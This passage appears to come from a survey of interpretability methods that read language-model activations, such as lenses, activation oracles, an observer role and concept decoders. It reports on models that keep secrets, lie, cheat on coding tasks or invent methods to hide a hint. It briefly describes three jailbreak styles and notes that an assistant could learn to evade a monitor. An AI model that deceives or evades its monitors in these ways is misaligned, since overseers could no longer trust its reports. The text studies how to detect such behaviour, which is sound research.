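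The set has to include predictors that ignore the activation, so the difference can't be negative on average, though it can be in a single case. If a predictor gives the right answer a 20% chance without the activation and 10% with it, the difference is −1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets such values as a sign that the model would do better to ignore its input.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals *mutual information*, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The two can differ when the set is limited, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from them. Decryption creates usable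 information even though processing a message can't increase its mutual information with anything else. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing can make the existing information easier to use. Usable information is closer to what researchers want to know about a layer, because a prompt may determine the answer to a hard problem long before any simple predictor could read the answer from the activations.

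Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the set of predictors isn't too complex, the error in an estimate of usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. In practice, though, training rarely finds the best predictor in the set. The estimate will be too low if the predictor given the activations is badly trained, or too high if the one without them is.

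A predictor that writes text uses the tokens it has already written as well as the activation $a$. The useful comparison for a text of tokens $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ is then the average of

$$\sum_t \log_2 \frac{q(s_t \mid s_{<t}, a)}{q(s_t \mid s_{<t})}$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $s_t$. If the text so far is "New York Ci", both probabilities of "ty" are close to 1, so the activation gets almost no credit for it.

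### The two-input network as a test case

The sum network, which computes exclusive or from the number of inputs that are on, is small enough to work out all these quantities by hand. Suppose that its four inputs are equally likely and that $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor. The hidden layer then has three possible states:

| Hidden state $(h_1, h_2)$ | Probability | Inputs that produce it | Output |
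|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1/4 | (1, 1) | 0 |

Without the hidden state, a predictor can do no better than give each input a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. With the hidden state, its loss is 0 for (0, 0) and (2, 1), where only one input is possible, and 1 bit for (1, 0), where two are possible. The average loss is 0.5 bits, so the hidden layer keeps 1.5 of the input's 2 bits. The hidden state also determines the output, so the loss for predicting the output falls from 1 bit to 0.

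Given the state (1, 0), a perfect predictor gives an output of 1 a probability of 100% and each of the two possible inputs a probability of 50%. These predictions show that the hidden layer keeps the number of active inputs but not which input was on.

The difference network produces the same outputs on these four inputs by another method. It also has the same scores, since its hidden layer keeps 1.5 bits of the input and determines the output. But it discards different information. Its hidden states always reveal which input was on if only one was, but not whether both were on or both were off. The predictions can therefore distinguish two networks with identical outputs, provided that researchers look at the predictions themselves and not only at the total number of bits.

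Predictors also have to predict the input as a whole. For the state (1, 0), separate probes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would each give 50%. Combining them as though they were independent would give each of the four inputs 25%, including two that can't produce this state. Predictors that write text avoid this problem, which is one advantage they have over a collection of probes. They write the digits one after the other, so they can give the first digit a probability of 50% and the second, given the first, a probability of 100%.

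If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the network also shows how computation can create usable information. No linear probe on $x_1$ and $x_2$ can predict exclusive or with a lower average loss than a coin toss, so the inputs carry 0 bits of usable information about the output. On the hidden layer, the score $2(h_1 - 2h_2) - 1$ is −1, 1 and −1 for the three states in the table. By multiplying this score by a large enough number, a linear probe can give the correct output a probability as close to 1 as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the hidden layer's contribution, which is to put the answer in a form that a linear step can use.

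Even perfect predictions don't reveal the rule $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. A predictor could get the same score by storing the three rows of the table, or by using the rule "the output is 1 if $h_1$ is 1", which ignores $h_2$. Both predictors agree with the network on every state it reaches by itself, but they can fail if a researcher patches in $h_2 = 1$ during a run on (1, 0). The network then outputs −1, while the rule using only $h_1$ gives 1 and the stored table has no entry for this state.

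### Between the ambitious and the pragmatic

Steinhardt presents learned predictors as a way to combine the approaches of the field's two camps. He thinks task-driven researchers are right to test their work against real behaviour but pay too little attention to how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. Advocates of full reverse engineering take this structure seriously, but he thinks their approach is very indirect and may not work.

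His alternative begins with a task that a system can't do well without learning something important about a network's internal structure. Researchers then train an AI assistant on this task with a lot of data, and design it so that people can extract what it learned. The task could be predicting the network's behaviour, predicting the effect of an intervention, or finding neurons whose removal switches a chosen behaviour on or off.

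Steinhardt argues that the result is pragmatic because people can ask the assistant about things they care about and often check the answers. It is ambitious because training pushes the assistant towards a complete understanding of the subject model, which he presumes a large enough assistant would reach with enough data. Unlike most researchers who use SAEs, he values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they undo superposition. Researchers could therefore replace the list of features with something more structured, such as logical formulas, and reward the assistant directly for answers that help people make better predictions.

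The pragmatic half of this claim is stronger, since people can compare predictions with behaviour however the assistant makes them. The ambitious half depends heavily on the task. In the sum network, predicting inputs and outputs does not determine the rule, even with unlimited data. Interventions help, because a single patched run rules out "the output is 1 if $h_1$ is 1". But each run eliminates only the rules that fail on it, and a large model allows far more interventions than anyone could carry out.

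The assistant can also learn only from the inputs that researchers give the subject model. Atkinson worries that all methods based on activations can miss behaviour that requires a very rare combination of circumstances, and he thinks predictors that read weights might eventually complement these methods. Even a complete understanding would at first exist only inside the assistant, so Olah's concern about having to trust the model that does the checking applies here too.

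### Earlier predictors of outputs and inputs

Researchers were predicting outputs from activations before it became a general research programme. A transformer uses a matrix $W_U$ to turn the final state of its residual stream into next-token scores. In 2020 a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens*, which applies $W_U$ to the stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Because all layers add to the same stream, this often gives a sensible list of words, especially in the later layers.

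The *tuned lens*, introduced by Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, first applies a linear map and a bias to the activation. Researchers train one such map for each layer to predict the subject model's final output. *Future Lens*, published by Koyena Pal and colleagues the same year, found that a single activation carries information about tokens several positions later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) credits such methods with several discoveries about how predictions develop from layer to layer. For example, models refine their predictions gradually, multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce another language, and examples with false answers in a prompt throw the prediction off only after a critical layer.

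In *InversionView* (2024), Huang, Panwar and colleagues instead predict inputs from activations. They define the information in an activation by its *preimage*, the set of inputs that produce it. In the sum network, the preimage of the activation (1, 0) consists of the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). There are too many possible texts to search them all, so the researchers train a decoder to sample inputs whose activations are similar to a given one. If the samples for an activation in an arithmetic problem all have the same last digit but otherwise differ, the activation probably contains that digit but not the rest of the input.

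The number of samples matters because a decoder that returned only the input (1, 0) for the hidden state (1, 0) would mislead readers into thinking that the hidden layer stores which input was on. Some later systems do rebuild a single text. For example, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to reproduce prompts from activations. *InversionView* uses its samples to form hypotheses about which information moves through a model. Its four case studies range from small transformers to GPT-2 and include circuits that the researchers verified with causal interventions.

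### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. They compute this lens from the subject model's derivatives instead of training it to predict. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much a small change in each input value changes each output value.

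The sum network shows why derivatives can provide information that predictions don't. Increasing $h_1$ slightly raises the output by the same amount, and increasing $h_2$ slightly lowers it by twice the increase. The Jacobian from the hidden layer to the output is therefore (1, −2), which are the weights in $y = h_1 - 2h_2$.

This works so neatly because the last step in the sum network is a weighted sum. In a transformer, many nonlinear layers may follow an activation, so the derivatives change from one prompt to the next. Gurnee and colleagues average them:

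$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position $t$ in them, and the effects on position $t$ and all later positions $t'$. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula gives the logit lens. The J-lens produces a ranked list of words that the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts. The averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from the activation's effect in any single prompt.

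Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose each input of the sum network is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Raising $x_1$ increases the output if $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1 and decreases it by the same amount if the sum is above 1. Each case happens half the time, so the average derivative is 0 even though the output almost always responds to $x_1$.

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed the word "spider" in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This alone doesn't show that the model uses the spider representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares a representation that the model doesn't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

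To test this, the researchers swapped concepts in the residual stream, where each word in the lens has its own direction. They measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 two-step problems like this one, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

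Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the number of legs, and that the swap doesn't work only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8".

Their main finding is that a small part of the activations has much of the effect on the model's answers. They call the combinations of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To measure its importance fairly, they found the model's representation of an unspoken concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and then split it into the part in the J-space and the rest. The J-space part usually contained 10% to 15% of the representation's variance. Swapping only this part redirected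 the answer in 61% of 90 problems. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. When the group replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the same language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, brought accuracy on two-step problems close to zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification.

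The group concludes that language models have a small set of representations that they can report and reason with flexibly, alongside much more automatic processing. It compares this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the models experience anything. They say they can't predict whether a model will use the J-space for a given task.

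In their comparison of the lenses, the tuned lens, which is a learned predictor, was the best at predicting the model's next token at every layer, and the J-lens was the worst. But across six kinds of problem, the J-lens found the most known intermediate steps and the tuned lens found the fewest. In a problem where the model had to get from Mars to "red", for example, the tuned lens already gave "red" in the layers where the J-lens still showed the earlier steps. In the early layers, the tuned lens beat the logit lens only because of its bias, which is the same for every activation. Comparing its loss with that of a predictor that doesn't see the activations, as in the definition of usable information, would show that this advantage doesn't come from information in the activations.

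The group that invented the J-lens also designed these tests and chose intermediate steps that the lens could name. Even so, the results are a warning about training a predictor only on the next token, because it can do well by skipping the steps people want to see. Training on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the effects of interventions, should make skipping those steps harder, but a comparison of three simple lenses can't show whether it does.

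The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. It lists "prompt" and "injection" separately, so a reader has to recognise that they belong together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold no reportable content or the lens can't read it. They also warn that a harmful behaviour might never show up in the J-space if training has made it routine. Learned predictors that write sentences can express relations between concepts, but they take much more compute to train and are more likely to produce claims that the activations don't support.

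## Predictors that answer questions about activations

Researchers can get sentences about an activation by giving it to a language model, whose layers already operate on vectors of this kind. They insert the activation where the model would normally process a word's vector, then ask about it in the rest of the prompt.

### Moving an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed that this can work without any training. Their procedure is a form of patching, but the activation moves into an unrelated prompt, which the researchers write so that the model will describe what it finds there:

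1. Run the subject model on a source prompt and save one activation, such as the one at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales".
2. Transform the activation if necessary, for instance with a linear map if a different model is going to read it.
3. Run the reading model on a target prompt that ends in a placeholder. To get descriptions, the researchers list a few names with a description after each, then write "x".
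4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one and let the model continue the text.

When Vicuna 13B read its own activations in this way, the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", layer 4 produced a description of a title held by queens, and layer 6 produced a correct description of Diana as the first wife of Prince Charles. The model seems to work backwards from the last word and take in more of the name at each layer.

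The same method can extract particular facts. If the activation for "United States" replaces x in the target prompt "The largest city in x", the model should continue with "New York City". On 12 such tasks with the model GPT-J, the untrained method did significantly better than a linear probe on six and significantly worse on one. It correctly identified a company's chief executive 48% of the time, against 5% for the probe. But the conditions favoured the untrained method, because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe, and the researchers counted the untrained method as correct if the answer appeared after inserting the activation at any layer.

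The reading model might also answer correctly even if the activation doesn't contain the executive's name. An activation for "Microsoft" might only identify the company, and the reading model's remaining layers could then recall who runs it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and can guarantee only that the reading model receives nothing else from the source prompt, so anything specific to that prompt must have come through the activation.

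### Training the reader on questions

Early layers normally receive vectors that are close to word embeddings, and activations from the middle of a network look quite different. Reading activations without fine-tuning the reading model is therefore often brittle. In *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt fine-tuned the reading model to handle this difference. The title is their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations.

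The main difficulty was getting examples with known answers, since nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means. Pan and colleagues instead gave the subject model an instruction that would affect its behaviour. For example, they might tell it to imagine being a pirate and ask what colour the sky is, and it replies "It be blue, matey". Another language model then writes a question about this behaviour ("How will the assistant speak?") and its answer ("Like a pirate"). The reading model, a copy of the subject model, receives the activations and the question, and training raises the probability it gives to the answer. The full dataset has 16,732 examples covering personas, goals and information in the prompt.

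In early experiments the reader often failed to generalise, partly because it could take a shortcut. The residual stream at each token still contains the token's own starting vector, so a reader given the activations for the pirate instruction can more or less read off the word "pirate". Pan and colleagues therefore often withheld those activations and supplied only those for the question about the sky. Attention has already carried some information about the pirate into them, so the reader can still answer, but it has to use what the model has computed.

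They then tested whether the reader could identify a person whom the subject model had secretly been told to imitate. The reader received only the activations on the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the text of the whole conversation, including the replies. The reader did better by 2.7 percentage points on a varied list of 25 people and by 18.7 points on a list of 25 scientists. In one conversation, the subject model hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, and only the reader identified Shannon. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4, because the activations came after a hidden instruction that named the person, which GPT-4 never saw. The result shows that a trained reader can recover hidden context from activations, but not that it does better than a model given the same text, including the instruction.

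Researchers can also use the trained reader to change the subject model. They choose a question and the desired answer, such as "Is this biased?" and "No", calculate how the activation would have to change to make that answer more likely, and adjust the subject model's weights accordingly. Of the methods compared in a test of stereotyping, only this one reduced bias by a statistically significant amount.

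### How an activation oracle works

Pan and colleagues trained their reader on a single type of data. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted one that could answer almost any question about activations from almost any source. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the subject model with a small set of additional trained weights (a LoRA adapter). Suppose a researcher has run the subject model on a film review and saved three activations from layer 18. The oracle's prompt is then:

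> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The three separate question marks are placeholders. The oracle processes the prompt normally until the end of its second layer, where the researcher adds one saved activation to the residual stream at each placeholder. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the saved activation, the new vector is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

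The fraction scales the saved activation $v_i$ to length 1, and the factor in front gives it the same length as $h_i$, the vector already there. For example, if $h_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). The result would be the same if $v_i$ were (0, 2), so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its length. This makes it easier to use activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, which can vary greatly in size. Researchers who want to know the size of a difference have to measure it separately.

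Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's vector with the activation, as Pan and colleagues had done. At the second layer, this made the vectors at the placeholders grow about 100,000-fold during training. Adding the activation to the placeholder's vector instead, scaled to the same length, solved the problem.

The oracle then learns from three tasks:

| Task | Example of a question | Training examples |
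|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden system prompt (Pan and colleagues' data) | What is the assistant's tone? | 64,000 |
| Yes/no classification, from seven existing datasets | Is this statement true? | 336,000 |
| Context prediction | Can you predict the previous 12 tokens that came before this? | 600,000 |

For context prediction, the researchers take activations from a stretch of web text or conversation and train the oracle to write the 1 to 20 tokens before or after it (an appendix gives a maximum of 50). This is the task that makes the oracle a predictor of inputs and outputs. The earlier tokens are part of the subject model's input, and attention can carry information about them into the activations. Later tokens can't affect the activations, so the oracle has to predict them by combining what the subject model has computed so far with its own knowledge of language. The oracle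 is never asked to predict the tokens that the activations belong to, so it can't succeed by repeating them.

However, predicting the next tokens only approximates predicting the subject model's outputs, because people and other models wrote the texts, and the subject model might have continued them differently.

The training set has about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training took 10 hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on newer H200s for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model.

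### Finding what fine-tuning put in

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on fine-tuned models, although they had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models. Several of the fine-tuned models come from a set that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues built to keep secrets. Twenty models in that set give hints about a word, such as "moon", but never say it. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model must get it from its weights. Karvonen's team told the model to reveal the word, but it didn't. They gave the oracle the activations from that prompt and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?"

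The oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which uses the logit lens. Other models receive an encoded instruction along with the user's question and follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered this instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline. When a model had learned to assume its user was a particular gender, the oracle identified that gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

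Black-box methods, which don't look inside the model, were harder to beat. The best one started the user's message with "The secret is" and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box results on two of the three types of secret but did worse on the third. In an informal test, the oracle could also flag some of Qwen3-8B's false claims about a film, but asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions could do the same.

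The secret-word score also depends heavily on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts found the word 4.4% of the time when given the activations for the whole prompt, but 21.6% of the time when given only the activation at the start of the assistant's reply. This gap is as large as the fully trained oracle's lead over the logit lens. A real auditor wouldn't know the secret in advance, so would have difficulty choosing the best position.

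The group also fine-tuned six models to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or promote dangerous sports. Half of the training data was ordinary conversation. This time they used model diffing. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations, and asked it what was happening in the text. An auditing agent received ten of the oracle's answers, could question both models, and had to say what the fine-tuning was about.

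With the oracle, the agent averaged 2 points out of 5. A score of 2 means that it identified the topic the model had been trained on, such as finance, but not that anything was wrong with the advice. An existing method for interpreting activation differences scored the same but needed tuning over about 100 runs for each task. Black-box auditing did slightly worse. Higher scores may have been out of reach, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic.

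Adding training tasks generally helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared training mixtures on 12 model-test pairs, and the full mixture did best on ten and was within the margin of error of the best on the other two. For example, when the oracles were asked about invented people that the open models had learned about in fine-tuning, their accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture.

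Adding tasks also added data, so the researchers ran another comparison on Qwen3-8B with the number of training examples fixed at 400,000. An oracle trained with 60% of the examples devoted to context prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on questions, even though its training included less than half as many questions. This is the best evidence so far that training an oracle to predict a model's inputs and outputs helps it answer questions about other things. However, the comparison covers only one small model, and the oracle trained on all one million examples did better still.

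### The recipes of 2026

These oracles often gave users vague or invented answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes this partly to the questions used in training. These questions are about details of a complicated prompt that an activation may not contain. When the oracle can't find the answer in the activations, training still rewards it for a good guess.

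Their replacement starts from the subject model's written reasoning. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. This change alone raised the oracle's score on the group's benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310. The benchmark combines 11 kinds of test, including finding secret words and predicting whether the model is about to change its mind, and corrects the scores for guessing.

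The researchers made three further changes:

- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, a little past the middle of Qwen3-8B, instead of one layer. This added about 0.05 in a separate comparison, and choosing a better single layer already gave half of that.
- For context prediction, they replaced web text with *on-policy* text, which the subject model has written itself. The next tokens are then its actual outputs, so predicting them should require more knowledge of what the model was about to do. The gain was only about 0.03.
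- They doubled the length of the added activation. In the example above, the formula would add (0, 10) instead of (0, 5). The overall gain was small, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%.

Together, the four changes brought the benchmark score to 0.435, but Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal. They say the main benefit is that the oracle is easier to work with, since it follows instructions better and gives more specific answers. They designed the benchmark around the complaints they were trying to fix, and they warn that the language models grading open-ended answers are unreliable.

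The number of activations an oracle reads can matter as much as its training. The group asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read only the last activation, and 2.10 when it read the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B's own answers to the same question, based on the full text, with about 20 activations and beat them with 50.

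Even when trained specifically for narrow tasks, oracles could match linear probes but never significantly beat them. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, but note that in many settings people can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

In August 2026, Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce published *Scaling activation oracles to trillion-parameter models*. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that Choi's team trained the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B to predict the model's behaviour and to reconstruct its input text. This training is closer to Steinhardt's original proposal than a method that depends on questions about system prompts.

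### Can a model read itself better than another model can?

Activation oracles usually start as copies of the model they read, and the two-input networks from earlier show why that could help. In the sum network, the hidden state (1, 0) means that exactly one input is on. In the difference network, it means that $x_1$ alone is on. The difference network would therefore treat a (1, 0) from the sum network as $x_1$ alone, even when $x_2$ was the input that was on. A copy of the sum network would already use the state correctly.

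Training can teach a different model to interpret unfamiliar activations, so the advantage of using a copy of the original model might be only temporary. A more capable reader may also compensate for being less familiar with the activations. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna 13B read activations from Vicuna 7B, the descriptions were generally better than when the smaller model read its own. A larger reader helped less in the Pythia family because the smaller model was already better at this task. The models in each pair were closely related, so these results are little evidence of how well readers from other families would do.

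An oracle could also become less reliable if it learns the habits of the model whose activations it reads. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies this by training oracles on activations from models that hide a word, and focuses on blind spots for particular concepts.

Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their own SAE features respond to and how patching an activation changes their output. Karvonen and colleagues report that these models explained their own computations better than a different model did. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, although later work by Zeng and colleagues didn't always find this advantage. In a more direct test, Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model about it, and the model could sometimes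 name the concept. Because Lindsey chose and inserted the concept, a correct answer is hard to explain as a guess from the text.

*Introspective Oversight* uses no separate reader. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer in an additional role, the *observer*, which can comment on a conversation between the user and the assistant. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and processes the same conversation, so it can draw on the assistant's computation at every layer and position, whereas an oracle receives only a selection of activations through placeholders.

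Some of the observer's training questions ask what the assistant will do next, and the researchers check the answers against several actual replies. In others, as in the pirate example, the observer has to explain the assistant's behaviour without seeing the instruction that the assistant is following. Between these steps, the researchers train the model to keep the assistant's replies close to the original ones.

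They compared the methods on five kinds of problem, including lies, cheating on coding tasks and telling users what they want to hear:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

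To test whether the observer benefited from sharing the assistant's weights, the researchers trained two larger models on the same questions about Qwen3.6-27B. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647, but that may be because the training suited them badly rather than because they lacked self-access. Both also did much worse than the model that read transcripts without such training. The observer's lead of 0.08 over that model is probably a fairer estimate of its advantage over outsiders, though part of the lead may come from the training rather than from access to the assistant's internals. The lead disappeared when the methods could reason before answering (0.823 against 0.822).

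A good score also doesn't show that the observer reports internal states. The researchers trained it only on visible behaviour, and they point out that it may have learned to model the assistant as any other predictor would. They didn't test its free-form answers or try it on models with hidden goals, and the cheating test had only 40 cases.

When the observer and the assistant share weights, training the observer also changes the assistant, a drawback that a separate oracle avoids. In this case the change seemed useful. Asking the new assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and every other monitoring method also worked better on it on average. But the assistant could also affect the observer, and a misaligned assistant might make it less reliable. The researchers also advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, since the assistant could learn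 to evade them.

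## Forcing the predictor through a readable bottleneck

An activation oracle can answer correctly without anyone being able to see how. Researchers can access what it has learned only through the questions they think to ask. If it answers that the assistant is worried about legal trouble, they can't tell whether the answer came from the activations or from the wording of the question.

One remedy is a *bottleneck*. Researchers split the predictor in two, and the second half receives information about an activation only through a narrow channel that people can read. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built classifiers on this principle, using concepts that people had chosen and labelled in advance. More recent systems learn what to put in the channel. One kind uses a short list of concepts, and another uses a few paragraphs of English.

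### Sixteen concepts per token

In December 2025 Huang and colleagues at Transluce introduced the *predictive concept decoder* (PCD). It consists of an encoder, which turns activations into a list of concepts, and a decoder, which reads the list and answers questions about the subject model. They built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each token, the encoder takes the model's activation $a$ from layer 15, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and computes

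$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Each of the 32,768 rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction that represents one concept. As in a TopK autoencoder, the encoder keeps only the largest values, here the top 16. The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns these 16 numbers back into a vector, which enters the decoder where a word's vector normally would. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter.

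The channel carries at most about 452 bits, while the original activation takes up 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice carries at most about 196 bits. The strengths of the 16 concepts add another 256 bits at the same precision.

The encoder never receives the question, so it has to list concepts that help with many different questions and can't fit the list to what the researcher wants to know.

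Both halves first learn from ordinary web text. Huang and colleagues cut each passage into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. Llama processes the prefix and the middle, the encoder reads the activations on the middle tokens, and the decoder has to predict the suffix. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\left(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, c_1, \ldots, c_{16}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is a suffix token and $c_1, \ldots, c_{16}$ are the encoded concept lists for the middle tokens. The decoder never receives the text of the prefix or the middle. Suppose the prefix introduces a violinist and the middle is about her move to Vienna. Attention carries some information about the violin into the middle activations, and the decoder will be better at predicting a suffix about a concert if the encoder passes on concepts related to music.

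People, not Llama, wrote the suffixes, so Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own probabilities. They expected this to help, but the concepts' readability stopped improving even earlier.

As in sparse autoencoders, many concepts die during training. In a run with 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the dictionary fell out of use. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues count a concept as dead if it hasn't made the top 16 for a million tokens. For each activation, they find the 500 dead concepts with the largest dot products and add a term to the loss:

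$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500} \sum_{i \in \text{dead}} w_i \cdot a$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. Training lowers this term by turning the directions slightly towards $a$, which helps concepts that were nearly active get back into the top 16. With this term, over 90% of the dictionary stayed in use.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. They kept only dialogues in which Llama's answers to several questions were consistent with the assumption, so the labels are based on Llama's behaviour. They trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on gender and age. After training on at least 36 million tokens of web text, it did about as well as a reader like Pan and colleagues', which receives the full activations.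 It did poorly when an SAE's encoder replaced the jointly trained one.

A list of concepts that the decoder can use can still confuse a person. In one example, a hidden instruction implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Huang and colleagues describe the decoder as a very rough stand-in for a human reader. Training makes the concepts legible to the decoder, and they help people only to the extent that people can read them the same way. An automated pipeline, like the one for SAE features, writes the labels after training. The decoder doesn't read these labels, so a wrong label can mislead a person without affecting the decoder's answer.

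### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

Huang and colleagues tested the PCD on behaviour that Llama often failed to report. In the first test, they used three kinds of jailbreak to get instructions for 50 harmful actions. One presents the instructions as part of a dream, another buries the request among harmless ones, and a third splits it into three words in a storytelling game. The decoder received Llama's activations on the prompt, but not on the reply, and was asked what the assistant was thinking about. It counted as aware of the jailbreak if it named the harmful action. On the dream prompts it did so 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%.

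On the storytelling prompts, awareness more than tripled when the researchers removed the bottleneck and gave the decoder the full activations, even though the decoder had never received such inputs in training. The 16 concepts had left out information that the decoder could have used.

The decoder without its bottleneck also did better than the comparison reader, which had the same architecture and training data but never had a bottleneck. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to use finer distinctions during training. That would be a reason to train with a bottleneck, but a user who then removes it no longer has a list to inspect.

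In the second test, Llama had to give the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers, which it hadn't memorised. The prompt supplied each answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told Llama to pretend it had worked the answer out. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever method. The PCD without its bottleneck revealed the hint most often, with the comparison reader close behind. With 16 concepts, the PCD had some success only after training on 72 million tokens. The decoder received activations from the message that contained both the hint and the order to conceal it, so it could have answered by recovering the message's text.

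The third test rules out that shortcut. The researchers added the direction for one of 58 concepts, such as trumpets or oceans, to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The PCD named the concept much more often than the comparison reader or Llama did, which is better evidence that the decoder can read activations. But an injected direction is much simpler than most of what a model computes by itself.

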